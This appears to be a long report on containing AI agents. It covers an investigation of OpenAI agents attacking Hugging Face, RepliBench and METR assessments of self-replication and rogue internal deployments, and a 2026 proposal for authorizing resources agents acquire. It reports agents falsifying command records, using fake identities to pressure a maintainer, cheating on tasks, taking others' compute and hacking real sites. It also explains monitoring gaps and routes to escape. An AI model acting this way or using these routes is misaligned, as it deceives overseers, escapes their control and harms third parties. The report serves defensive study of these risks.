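The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, some of which they didn't catch for a while, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands whose records the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore good estimates rather than exact counts.

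OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, added one of the seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Axios pointed out that the investigation focused on one week in July although OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs in May. OpenAI told the investigators that it chose June 26 because agents first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates suit a study of the Hugging Face attack but leave out the first escapes and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster.

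In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) criticized OpenAI for not publishing the instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on this. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI clearly instructed the agents to use only the specified vulnerability.

The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text, and they praise it for inviting them back twice and sharing more data. They acknowledge that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they knew their work might discourage other companies from letting outsiders investigate. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell which judgment calls this awareness affected.

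## Getting compute from outside providers: RepliBench and later tests

OpenAI had no control over the machines that its agents took over at Modal. An agent could get a machine equally beyond its operator's control without a break-in, by opening an account with a hosting company and paying for a server.

A machine that an agent rents from an outside provider is outside every boundary that contains the agent. Suppose an agent works in a microVM on a company's cluster, behind the cluster's firewall, and the company has a service control policy on its AWS accounts. If the agent requests a server in one of those accounts, the server is outside the microVM and the firewall, but the service control policy still applies and an administrator can delete the server. If the agent rents a server from another provider under a new account, none of the three applies. The provider's defaults and the agent's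 own choices determine the network limits. The company can monitor at most the traffic between the agent and the server, and only the provider or someone with the account's credentials can shut the server down.

The provider still controls the hypervisor and the network and can end the rental. But it enforces its own terms of service and cannot know what the company had forbidden the agent to do.

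### A rule for machines the experimenters own

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) required containment to be enforced from a privilege domain that the agents in their experiments couldn't reach. An agent that controls a virtual machine also controls any protection inside it, so they placed every control in the host or its supporting services.

The host blocked outgoing traffic by default. A proxy gave the agents the appearance of internet access but served only software that the team had already stored. Further rules blocked outgoing connections from the lab's own servers, including any that the proxy might make. OpenAI's agents reached the internet that summer through a service similar to the proxy, the package server. Another service prevented anyone from accidentally running the agent outside the sandbox, and an automatic check restored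 the containment settings if something disrupted them.

The rule works in a lab because the same people own the virtual machine and the level above it. With a rented server, the provider owns the level above, so neither the agent nor the operator who wants to contain it can reach that level.

An operator therefore has to apply the rule earlier, in the environment where the agent would place the order. A firewall outside the sandbox can block hosting companies' websites and APIs, and the operator can keep payment details and spending accounts away from the agent. Once an agent has bought a server, containment depends on what the provider and the payment company choose to enforce.

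### How RepliBench broke the problem down

Researchers were testing whether agents could get their own resources well before 2025. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's combined abilities to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark for the replication part. As AISI's *RepliBench* explains, the institute started from the outcome, an agent that copies itself across the internet, and worked backwards through what this would require until each requirement was small enough to test. It ended up with four main abilities:

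- Obtaining resources: getting the money or compute to run new copies.
- Obtaining weights: extracting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the place where its developer keeps them.
- Replicating onto compute: setting up a working copy on a new machine.
- Persistence: keeping access to the machine and staying out of human control for a long time.

An agent can escape its operator's limits without copying the model's weights, by running a program on a rented server that calls the model through the developer's API. The developer can then stop the agent by cutting off its access to the API, but this doesn't work if the weights are on the server too.

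The benchmark has 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks, according to the announcement's text, although a figure caption gives 86. One task was to sign up for an AWS account, with simulated email and text-message verification. Another was to set up copies across a network of machines and check whether a copy could do the same. AISI ran everything in a sandbox and, where possible, used simulated versions of cloud providers and payment companies.

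AISI reported scores as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent,

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

The best of the seven models AISI tested had a pass@10 (the chance of at least one success in ten attempts) above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used the hardest versions. A model could reach these scores while failing most of its attempts, since a 7% success rate per attempt gives a pass@10 of 52%.

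The models did best at getting compute. They could navigate providers' websites, choose a server of a suitable size and start it. They could also handle cryptocurrency payments, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

Every model failed the identity check. Banks and other financial companies use "know your customer" (KYC) checks to confirm that a customer is a real person and is who they claim to be, and AISI asked the models to get an invented person past a simple version of one. It concluded from the results that models would face serious barriers to traditional financial services without human help. It also expected scores on this task to rise substantially, because image generators had improved since the tests. The models also had trouble setting up lasting copies and getting past realistic protections on model weights.

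According to AISI, a model that can't do every component task probably can't replicate on its own, so failure is useful evidence of safety, but success on every task would not show that a model could carry out the whole sequence. The simulated services also make the tasks easier than they would be in real life. But some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, so the scores are an uncertain guide to what those models could do if they tried.

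### Later measurements

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. Because these figures cover only part of the benchmark, they can't be compared directly with the "15 of 20" result. As in April, models were best at getting money and compute, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping them running.

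AISI still thought models unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. It added in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate or would try to.

As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer article about self-replication results, so the latest figures describe models from summer 2025. Current models would probably score much higher, because AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months.

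*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) showed that publicly available models could copy themselves to other computers without human help, and that the copies could make further copies. This makes AISI's finding that models were poor at the later steps less reassuring. The study provides little evidence about the identity check, because none of the models had to buy anything.

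Air and colleagues trace how AI companies' safety policies have come to give replication less weight. Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication as an ability that would require stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that doesn't by itself require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. The companies therefore have less reason to publish a replication score in each new model's system card, even though the ability is now easier to demonstrate.

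### Payment, identity, limits and abuse detection

Payment, identity checks, account limits and abuse detection satisfy the rule Guan and colleagues adopted, because they run on systems an ordinary customer can't control. They were designed to prevent fraud, unpaid bills and misuse of the provider's service, so each covers only part of what an operator would want.

| Gate | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
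|---|---|---|
| Payment | Purchases with no valid payment method, or above a spending limit | How the agent uses a server it has paid for |
| Identity verification | An account in an invented name | An agent acting for a real customer |
| Account limits | Too many servers, or very large ones | One small server with an open internet connection |
| Abuse detection | Activity that the provider recognizes as misuse | Activity that looks normal but breaks the operator's rules |

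A card payment gives a provider some assurance of the customer's identity, because a bank has normally checked the identity of anyone with a card. The models in RepliBench could already make cryptocurrency payments, which don't give the same assurance, so a provider that accepts them would need its own identity check.

Account limits and abuse detection also affect how many attempts an agent gets, which makes a big difference to scores like AISI's. Suppose an agent must complete four steps, with a 7% chance of success per attempt at each. With ten attempts at each step, it completes all four about 7% of the time, but with only one attempt at each, its chance is about 1 in 42,000. A provider that suspends an account after a failed check brings the agent's chance of success closer to the second figure, even if the check is far from perfect.

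None of this helps much if the agent is very likely to succeed on its first attempt. It also doesn't help if a person has already passed the checks for the agent, which companies began offering as a service in 2026.

### Agents as paying customers

Cloudflare, which sells hosting and other internet services, announced in April 2026 that agents could open accounts, start paid subscriptions, buy domain names and deploy software for their users (Cloudflare, 2026). It designed the system with the payments company Stripe, whose product Stripe Projects was then in open beta.

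The user first signs in to Stripe. The agent can then look through a catalog of services from different companies and choose what it needs. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare creates an account if the user doesn't have one. A user who already has an account must grant access to it. Cloudflare then issues a credential that the agent can use to deploy software. Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never receives the card number.

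A person has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and the agent asks for a payment method if Stripe doesn't have one on file. Cloudflare says no other human steps are required. Stripe quotes an executive at Fly.io, another hosting company, as saying an agent can now set up everything an application needs "without needing a human in the loop to get credentials."

This is a better arrangement than giving an agent a credit card. The account belongs to a real person, who receives the bill and can close the account. Stripe also limits spending to $100 a month with any one provider by default. But an agent that uses five providers could spend $500 a month, and $100 can pay for a small server that runs all month.

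Stripe Projects also changes what an operator can learn from RepliBench's identity task. AISI treated a model's inability to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check as a barrier to getting resources without human help. An agent using Stripe Projects doesn't need a fake identity, because a real person is signed in. The check confirms who is responsible for the account, but not whether that person knew about a particular purchase or would have approved it.

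Cloudflare's announcement doesn't describe any way for the provider to learn what limits the agent was under when it ordered. If an operator lets an agent contact only a package index, Stripe and Cloudflare, software that the agent deploys on Cloudflare runs under Cloudflare's network rules rather than the operator's, as container C ran under the container service's rules. The operator can leave Stripe off the list of permitted sites or require a person to approve each new service. Zhu and Wang's proposal would add a check between buying a resource and using it.

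Other companies can take Stripe's role. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users, including makers of coding agents, to request accounts for those users with a single API call. Each platform will have to decide how much an agent may buy and when to ask the user. An operator may not know that a tool has gained the ability to open accounts until one appears.

### What US law requires of cloud providers

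In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Executive Order 13984 requires the department to propose such rules for foreign customers who open or keep an account (Justia, 2024). Each provider would need a customer identification program that meets minimum standards.

The rule had not taken effect as of March 2025, when AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, last collected a copy for its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The entry still lists it as a proposal. In March 2026 the president extended the national emergency over malicious cyber activity underlying the order, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The extension preserves part of the legal basis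 for a rule but doesn't bring one into force.

A finished rule of this kind would make it harder for an agent to open an account in the name of an invented foreigner, but it would not affect an agent whose American user has signed in. Even a provider that knows who its customer is may not know that an agent is using the account.

A different US rule on rented computing took effect on November 19, 2026. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing power was not an export, so a data center could rent out chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would require a license. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries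 to get around export restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's parent is headquartered in one of these places. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, equivalent to several hundred Nvidia H100 chips. The law firm advises data center operators to consider how the rule affects their customer checks.

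Those checks might occasionally expose an agent's account, but the rule concerns where large corporate customers are based. An agent renting one server for its own purposes would fall far below the threshold, whichever country its user lives in.

### What agents have tried to do

Air and colleagues distinguish whether a system could replicate if it tried (capability) from whether it would try (propensity). RepliBench measures capability, because the researchers tell the model what to do. In December 2025, AISI reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

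In some experiments, however, models have tried to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested did so when they had access to a Kubernetes cluster and were under operational pressure. Such results show that a situation can prompt the behaviour, but not how often agents meet that situation in ordinary work.

The best recent evidence about outside accounts comes from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

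In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with instructions for using accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of its security alert, but it had to work with GitHub to remove the material stored there. A rented server would have posed the same problem, and it could also have kept running programs in the meantime.

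AISI had allowed the connections the agents used, so the agents had not broken out of their sandbox. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and it couldn't say for certain when the agents understood that the people they contacted were real.

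AISI's report mentions no rented computers. OpenAI's agents ran programs on outside machines that year, but without renting them. Neither case shows an agent deciding to buy a server without permission, but together they make it hard to assume that no agent would. An agent inside an AI company may also have little reason to buy one, since a rogue deployment (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission) could use the company's own computers.

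## Unapproved agents inside AI companies: METR's risk report

AI companies have some of the largest collections of computers in the world, and they let agents start jobs on them as part of ordinary research. An agent there could start a job that runs more agents, without anyone approving or watching them, and it wouldn't need an account with a hosting company to do so.

Buck Shlegeris of the safety research group Redwood Research named this possibility in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024). He defines a rogue deployment as one in which a developer's model runs without the safety measures that the developer applies to every use of the model, including use by its own staff. One such measure is having a weaker, more trusted model monitor what the stronger one does.

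The definition separates two kinds of catastrophe. In the first, the safety measures stay in place but fail to spot or stop what the model is doing. In the second, a failure while the measures are in place lets the model run without them, and the model then causes the catastrophe. Shlegeris uses "catastrophe" only for the final harm, such as an AI starting a war, so an escape from the data center doesn't count as one by itself.

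A rogue deployment is external if the model runs on hardware its developer doesn't control, and internal if it runs in the developer's own data center. The model can start one itself, and so can an outside hacker or an employee who skips a safety step out of laziness.

### How an approved job could lead to an unmonitored agent

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to compare two training methods. The company records the agent's commands, and a second model reviews them. The agent sends a job to the cluster, which starts it under the engineer's account.

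If the job only trains a small model, the safety measures still cover every agent involved. But if the program in the job repeatedly calls a language model and runs its output as commands, the job is a second agent. The company's review covers the first agent's session, so unless the company also reviews jobs on the cluster, nobody reviews what the second agent does. The company is then in Shlegeris's second situation instead of his first, because of one request that the first agent had permission to make.

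This is the same situation as container C in the opening example, except that the new environment holds an agent that can start its own jobs. That agent can also keep running after the engineer closes the first agent's session. The company owns the computers, so it can end the job at any time if it knows which job to end.

A company could review requests at the service that runs the model instead of in each coding tool. That would cover any agent that uses the service, whichever job it runs in, but not one that had obtained the model's weights and ran its own copy, so the weights need separate protection.

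### Breaking out, full escape and infiltration

People now use "rogue" for almost anything an agent does without permission. METR's president discussed OpenAI's July incident at a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) worries that such phrases leave people talking past each other, and separates four types. Breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment had already happened by October 2026. The other two types, full escape and infiltration by an insider, were still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

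For containment, the types differ mainly in who can still stop the agent. An operator can often cut off an agent that has broken out of its sandbox, but can't stop one that has fully escaped, for example by running a copy of its weights on an outside machine. The replication tests measure the skills an agent would need for a full escape.

An infiltrator may not need to cross any boundary, because it can work with access the company gave it. A rogue internal deployment fits this type best. A firewall at the edge of the company's network does little against it, since nothing has to leave the network. The July takeover of OpenAI's cluster comes close, but those agents had to break through several limits first.

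### What METR examined

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents could start rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR published the results in May.

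METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This definition only partly overlaps with Shlegeris's. METR's would fit better if an agent started other agents without permission and the company's monitoring happened to cover them, while Shlegeris's would fit better if an employee knowingly ran the model without its safety measures.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. Testing a model by itself reveals little about opportunity, which depends on the permissions and monitoring at the company that runs it. METR therefore assessed companies, and designed the assessment so that it could be repeated periodically instead of waiting for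 each new model.

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

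### Permissions, compute and detection

Agents could plausibly start a deployment largely because of the permissions they already had. In *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, presenter Rob Wiblin explains that an agent working for an employee can usually use the employee's normal tools, including ways to start cloud jobs, and that a company's monitoring of agents may miss some of those jobs. He also says that at technology companies in general, most people who use agents let them act without asking for approval each time.

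The employee's permissions also limited a deployment's initial size. In Wiblin's summary, agents could get roughly as much compute as the person they worked for and set up machines to run more agents on it. They could also hide this from a user who was only casually monitoring them.

Such a deployment can stay within the employee's permissions. Whether it breaks non-amplification depends on what the employee's agent was allowed to pass on, and a company that lets agents inherit a person's account may never have set that limit. Cognition's rule is that an agent should have the permissions of the engineer who started it, but that wouldn't prevent a rogue deployment of this size.

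According to Wiblin, anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI who wanted access to the weights needed a second person's approval. An agent that had inherited one employee's permissions would therefore still have had to persuade someone else. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Meta had no such protection that Wiblin knew of.

The agents' skills were very uneven. When they could easily check their progress, as when rewriting a program or looking for security flaws, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an opponent would do. METR's tests included eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to figuring out how to mimic sunlight. Wiblin also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to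 make as much money as it could, and made nothing in any of four runs.

This unevenness helps explain why starting a deployment was plausible and sustaining one was not. A start may take only a few actions. An agent that wants to spread, keep its access and survive an investigation has to get a long series of actions right, and each gives the company another chance to notice. If each action has an independent chance d of alerting someone, the chance that n actions all go unnoticed is

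(1 − d)ⁿ.

If d is 1%, an agent has a 90% chance of getting through ten actions but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500.

Real actions aren't independent, though. If the company's monitoring doesn't cover a job at all, it won't catch anything the job does, however long it runs. The company then has to rely on other records, such as cloud logs, bills and network traffic. An agent would have to keep all of these consistent with its story.

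METR thought that monitors that read a model's written reasoning were likely to work. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and their designs prevented them from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies' monitoring varied in quality but had already caught many cases of harmful behaviour. In a three-week exercise inside Anthropic, a METR researcher found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, but METR judged that models of the time would find it very hard to defeat.

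METR's reassuring finding about robustness assumes that the company is trying to stop the agent. An agent that couldn't survive an investigation can keep running until someone opens one and follows through. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert correctly but let the run continue.

### Why an agent would take compute

An agent might take extra compute to finish a task, or to look as if it has finished. It might also want the compute for its own goals, which would give it a reason to keep the machines after the task was over. There is much better evidence for the task-related motives than for goals of its own.

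METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or appear to have completed it. The kinds of overstepping METR lists include using or acquiring resources that an agent wasn't meant to have. According to the report as Wiblin quotes it, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough.

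In another case, someone told Opus 4.6 to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account they provided, but the account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scorer checked only the output, so it searched online for a free AI model and finished the task with that, using somebody else's compute.

Wiblin thinks this is the main reason a model might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026. Agents usually have a compute budget, and an agent with more compute is more likely to complete its task and win the approval it was trained to seek. Training can also reinforce cheating, since a model that gets away with it receives the same reward as one that solved the problem.

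For the second motive, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. It did not put much weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment. The introduction to Wiblin's video goes further, describing models pursuing "their own independent goals, like acquiring more compute", but the video's examples show models trying to complete their tasks.

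Incidents since then mostly fit the same pattern. After Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Anthropic called the actions misaligned but reported that the models pursued no goals beyond the exercises and in some cases tried to stop the task. It found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, though it published a transcript for others to examine. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American much the same about OpenAI's agents: "It's not gone rogue. Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." However, an agent that is only trying to cheat can still start a rogue deployment under METR's definition, which doesn't include motive.

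The lack of known cases is evidence that not many models of early 2026 were seeking power for its own sake. An agent with long-term aims might try to hide them, but these models were bad at stealth, so if many had been seeking power, some would probably have given themselves away. The lack of known cases will be weaker evidence as models become better at hiding what they do.

The two motives call for different responses. If an agent takes compute because its budget is too small for the task, it may help to let the agent request more, or to reward it for admitting that it can't finish. Neither would do much about an agent that takes compute for its own purposes. Limits on which jobs an agent can start, and monitoring that covers those jobs, work in both cases.

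A company can also underestimate the risk by looking only for bad intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticizes Anthropic's August report on the dangers of its models for focusing on intentional harm, when most of the harm in OpenAI's incident was incidental. An agent that starts an unmonitored job to speed up an experiment can waste compute or damage other people's work, and the job may keep running after the experiment ends.

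### What the companies could withhold

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Any company could leave for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved the first non-public information about itself for the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

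METR depends on good relations with the companies it assesses, and it says this affected its judgment calls. It objected to relatively few redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from the report which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

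These limits probably matter less for the finding that agents could start small deployments, since companies had little reason to remove evidence against it. The finding that agents couldn't make those deployments robust depends more on what companies told METR about their monitoring, which METR had tested from the inside at only one of the four.

### Assessments since March

METR expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It does not appear to have published a second report covering several companies by early December.

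The models have improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown nearly fivefold between the end of METR's assessment window and the paper's November results. But agents were already strong at software in March. Poor stealth and judgment held them back, and progress on software tasks is only indirect evidence that these have improved.

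Anthropic assesses the same danger in its own risk reports. In February 2026 it listed "persistent rogue internal deployment" among eight pathways by which misaligned models could cause severe harm, and the August report includes this pathway too. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The August report also includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Shlegeris's definition would cover those agents if they lacked the usual safety measures, even if an employee had started them.

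Anthropic argues, in part, that it would detect and deal with a persistent rogue deployment. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic would probably detect a deployment as extensive as the company's definition requires, but doubts its monitoring more generally. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Verma (2026) similarly argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

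Outside reviewers have had mixed access to the evidence behind such claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A month earlier, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) had recommended this kind of access for evaluators, who would examine how companies monitor their internal agents, what permissions the agents have, and how well aligned the models are. It also called for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

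More access has not always meant more public evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research, rather than rogue deployments. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. An assessment of rogue deployments might also be redacted, because a detailed account of gaps in a company's monitoring would help an agent evade that monitoring.

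## Checking a resource before the agent may use it: a 2026 authorization proposal

A company that approves an agent's request for a server may not know what the server will be able to do. In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a further check after the provider has delivered a resource and before the agent can use it. The check covers anything that gives an agent new authority, including computers, credentials, accounts, paid services and other agents.

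Cloud providers already do part of this. AWS, for example, refuses to launch a server with a role that the requester isn't allowed to pass to it. Zhu and Wang want one rule that works across providers and also covers resources that have no such check, like a free account.

### From request to use

A broker, which is a program between the agent and the providers, handles each order in six steps.

1. Propose: The agent asks for a resource. The broker compares the request with the task's grant, a signed statement of what the task may acquire, from which providers and for what purpose.
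2. Reserve: The broker has the money or quota for the order set aside.
3. Dispatch: The broker records the order and sends it to the provider with an identifying key, so that a retry after a crash doesn't count as a second order.
4. Quarantine: Whatever the provider returns goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
5. Resolve: A program called a resolver finds out from the provider what the resource can actually do, such as which role it has, which networks it can reach and whether it can create anything else.
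6. Activate: The broker decides whether the agent may have the resource, given everything the task already has.

If the answer is yes, the agent gets a handle, a reference that works only through the broker. It never receives the underlying password or key. Each time the agent uses the handle, the broker checks again and issues a permit for that one action. An approval therefore stops working if someone later changes the policy or the resource's role.

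Quarantine is harder for a server than for a password in a vault, because a server may start running programs as soon as it exists. Zhu and Wang suggest creating the server switched off or cut off from the network, or using a gateway to keep the agent out. The gateway looks like the weakest option, because blocking the agent's access doesn't by itself stop a running server from using its role.

### Three orders that pass the usual checks

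In the first example, a task may spend twenty dollars on one isolated machine with read-only access. The agent orders the machine, the payment goes through and the receipt confirms delivery. But the machine comes with an administrator's credential and can reach outside networks. The checks on the payment and on the agent's permission to place the order both pass, because they examine the order rather than the delivered machine. The resolver would find the credential, and the broker would then refuse to activate the machine.

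Better records wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose two deliveries have identical records, but one machine is safe and the other is not. A rule based only on the records must treat them alike, so it either admits the unsafe machine or rejects the safe one. Zhu and Wang conclude that the broker needs to inspect the delivered machine or have a reliable upper limit on what the provider could have delivered.

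In the second example, the policy allows the task one active worker, but the agent signs up for four free ones under four names. The sign-ups stay within the spending limit because they cost nothing, and each appears to be the first. The broker has to establish that the same party controls all four accounts. It can then activate one worker and leave the other three in quarantine.

In the third example, a task has a budget of twenty dollars and a limit of one active credential. The agent buys a credential for twenty dollars and gets a refund, but the provider never cancels the credential. The budget check would now allow another purchase, which would give the agent two working credentials for the price of one. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a refund changes only the payment record. The first credential counts towards the limit until reliable evidence shows that nobody can use it any more.

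### Why a budget is not enough

A budget that counted workers and credentials instead of dollars would handle the second and third examples, provided it recognized the four names as one customer and ignored refunds. Zhu and Wang's better argument for something more complicated than a budget is that some permissions are risky in combination. One of their policies lets a task access sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both, because a task that could do both could leak the data.

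No budget can express some rules of this kind. Suppose a task may have two machines that read customer data or two that publish, but never one of each. A budget charges r for a reading machine and p for a publishing machine, with a limit of L. To allow two of either kind, it needs

2r ≤ L and 2p ≤ L.

Adding these and dividing by two gives

r + p ≤ L,

so the budget also allows one of each, which is the forbidden combination. Using several budgets at once doesn't help, because the same argument applies to every one of them.

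Zhu and Wang therefore use a graph whose nodes are grants and resources and whose connections record which inputs produced which resource. Before activating a grant or resource, the broker adds it to a draft of the graph and checks the policy against the whole draft. The policy can then limit how many workers a task has, which resources one party may hold together, or how many times authority may pass from one agent to the next.

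To keep this manageable, any graph that satisfies the policy must still satisfy it after someone removes a resource or narrows its permissions. Shutting down a resource therefore can't break the task's safety rules. But this means a requirement such as "keep at least two servers running" can't be one of those rules, and the operator has to check it separately.

### Non-amplification and split orders

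Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties. Their version of non-amplification has two parts. For each grant,

what its active resources can do ⊆ what the grant allows someone to derive from it.

The graph of all active resources must also satisfy the policy at every moment. This second requirement limits the total, which the simpler rule does not do because it applies to only one child at a time.

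"Split non-evasion" means that dividing an order doesn't change the outcome. Whether an agent requests four workers together, one at a time, under different names or through different subagents, the broker applies the same limit to the same additions to the graph. It may activate some of the workers, but it refuses the first one that would break the policy. A second grant doesn't provide a new allowance if it has the same issuer, controlling party and policy version.

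Both guarantees are relative to a policy that someone has to write. If the policy lets a task acquire an administrator's credential, the broker will activate one without violating the theorem.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs rest on eleven assumptions. The most important is complete mediation, which requires every covered acquisition and every protected use to go through the broker. Zhu and Wang's arrangement for coding agents does not cover ordinary shell commands, direct network access, direct connections to a container service or unregistered tool servers. An operator has to close those routes, including the one o1-preview used, by other means. The guarantee also would not cover an agent that stole a cloud credential and called the provider directly, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

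The resolver also has to be accurate. If it can't determine a relevant fact about a resource, it must assume the worst case the evidence allows or leave the resource in quarantine. It must also detect later changes, such as a running server being given a wider role.

The proposal also assumes that it is possible to recognize when four accounts belong to one party, which is hard with outside providers. Zhu and Wang say their guarantee about split orders does not hold without this assumption.

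The last demanding assumption is that checking a permit, marking it as used and carrying out the action happen as one indivisible step, so that nothing can change in between. A broker that approves an action and then makes an ordinary call to a cloud service doesn't meet this condition. Either the service or a gateway in front of it has to accept the permit.

Even if every assumption holds, the check might not stop a program on an approved GPU from mining cryptocurrency unless the program's network traffic has to go through the broker.

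### Sixty scripted orders

Zhu and Wang first tested their rules on 60 scripted sequences of events. The sequences covered paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and subagent identities. Each of these five kinds of resource had four harmless cases and eight unsafe ones, such as a delivered resource more powerful than the one ordered, a split order, a restored credit or a permission that changed just before use.

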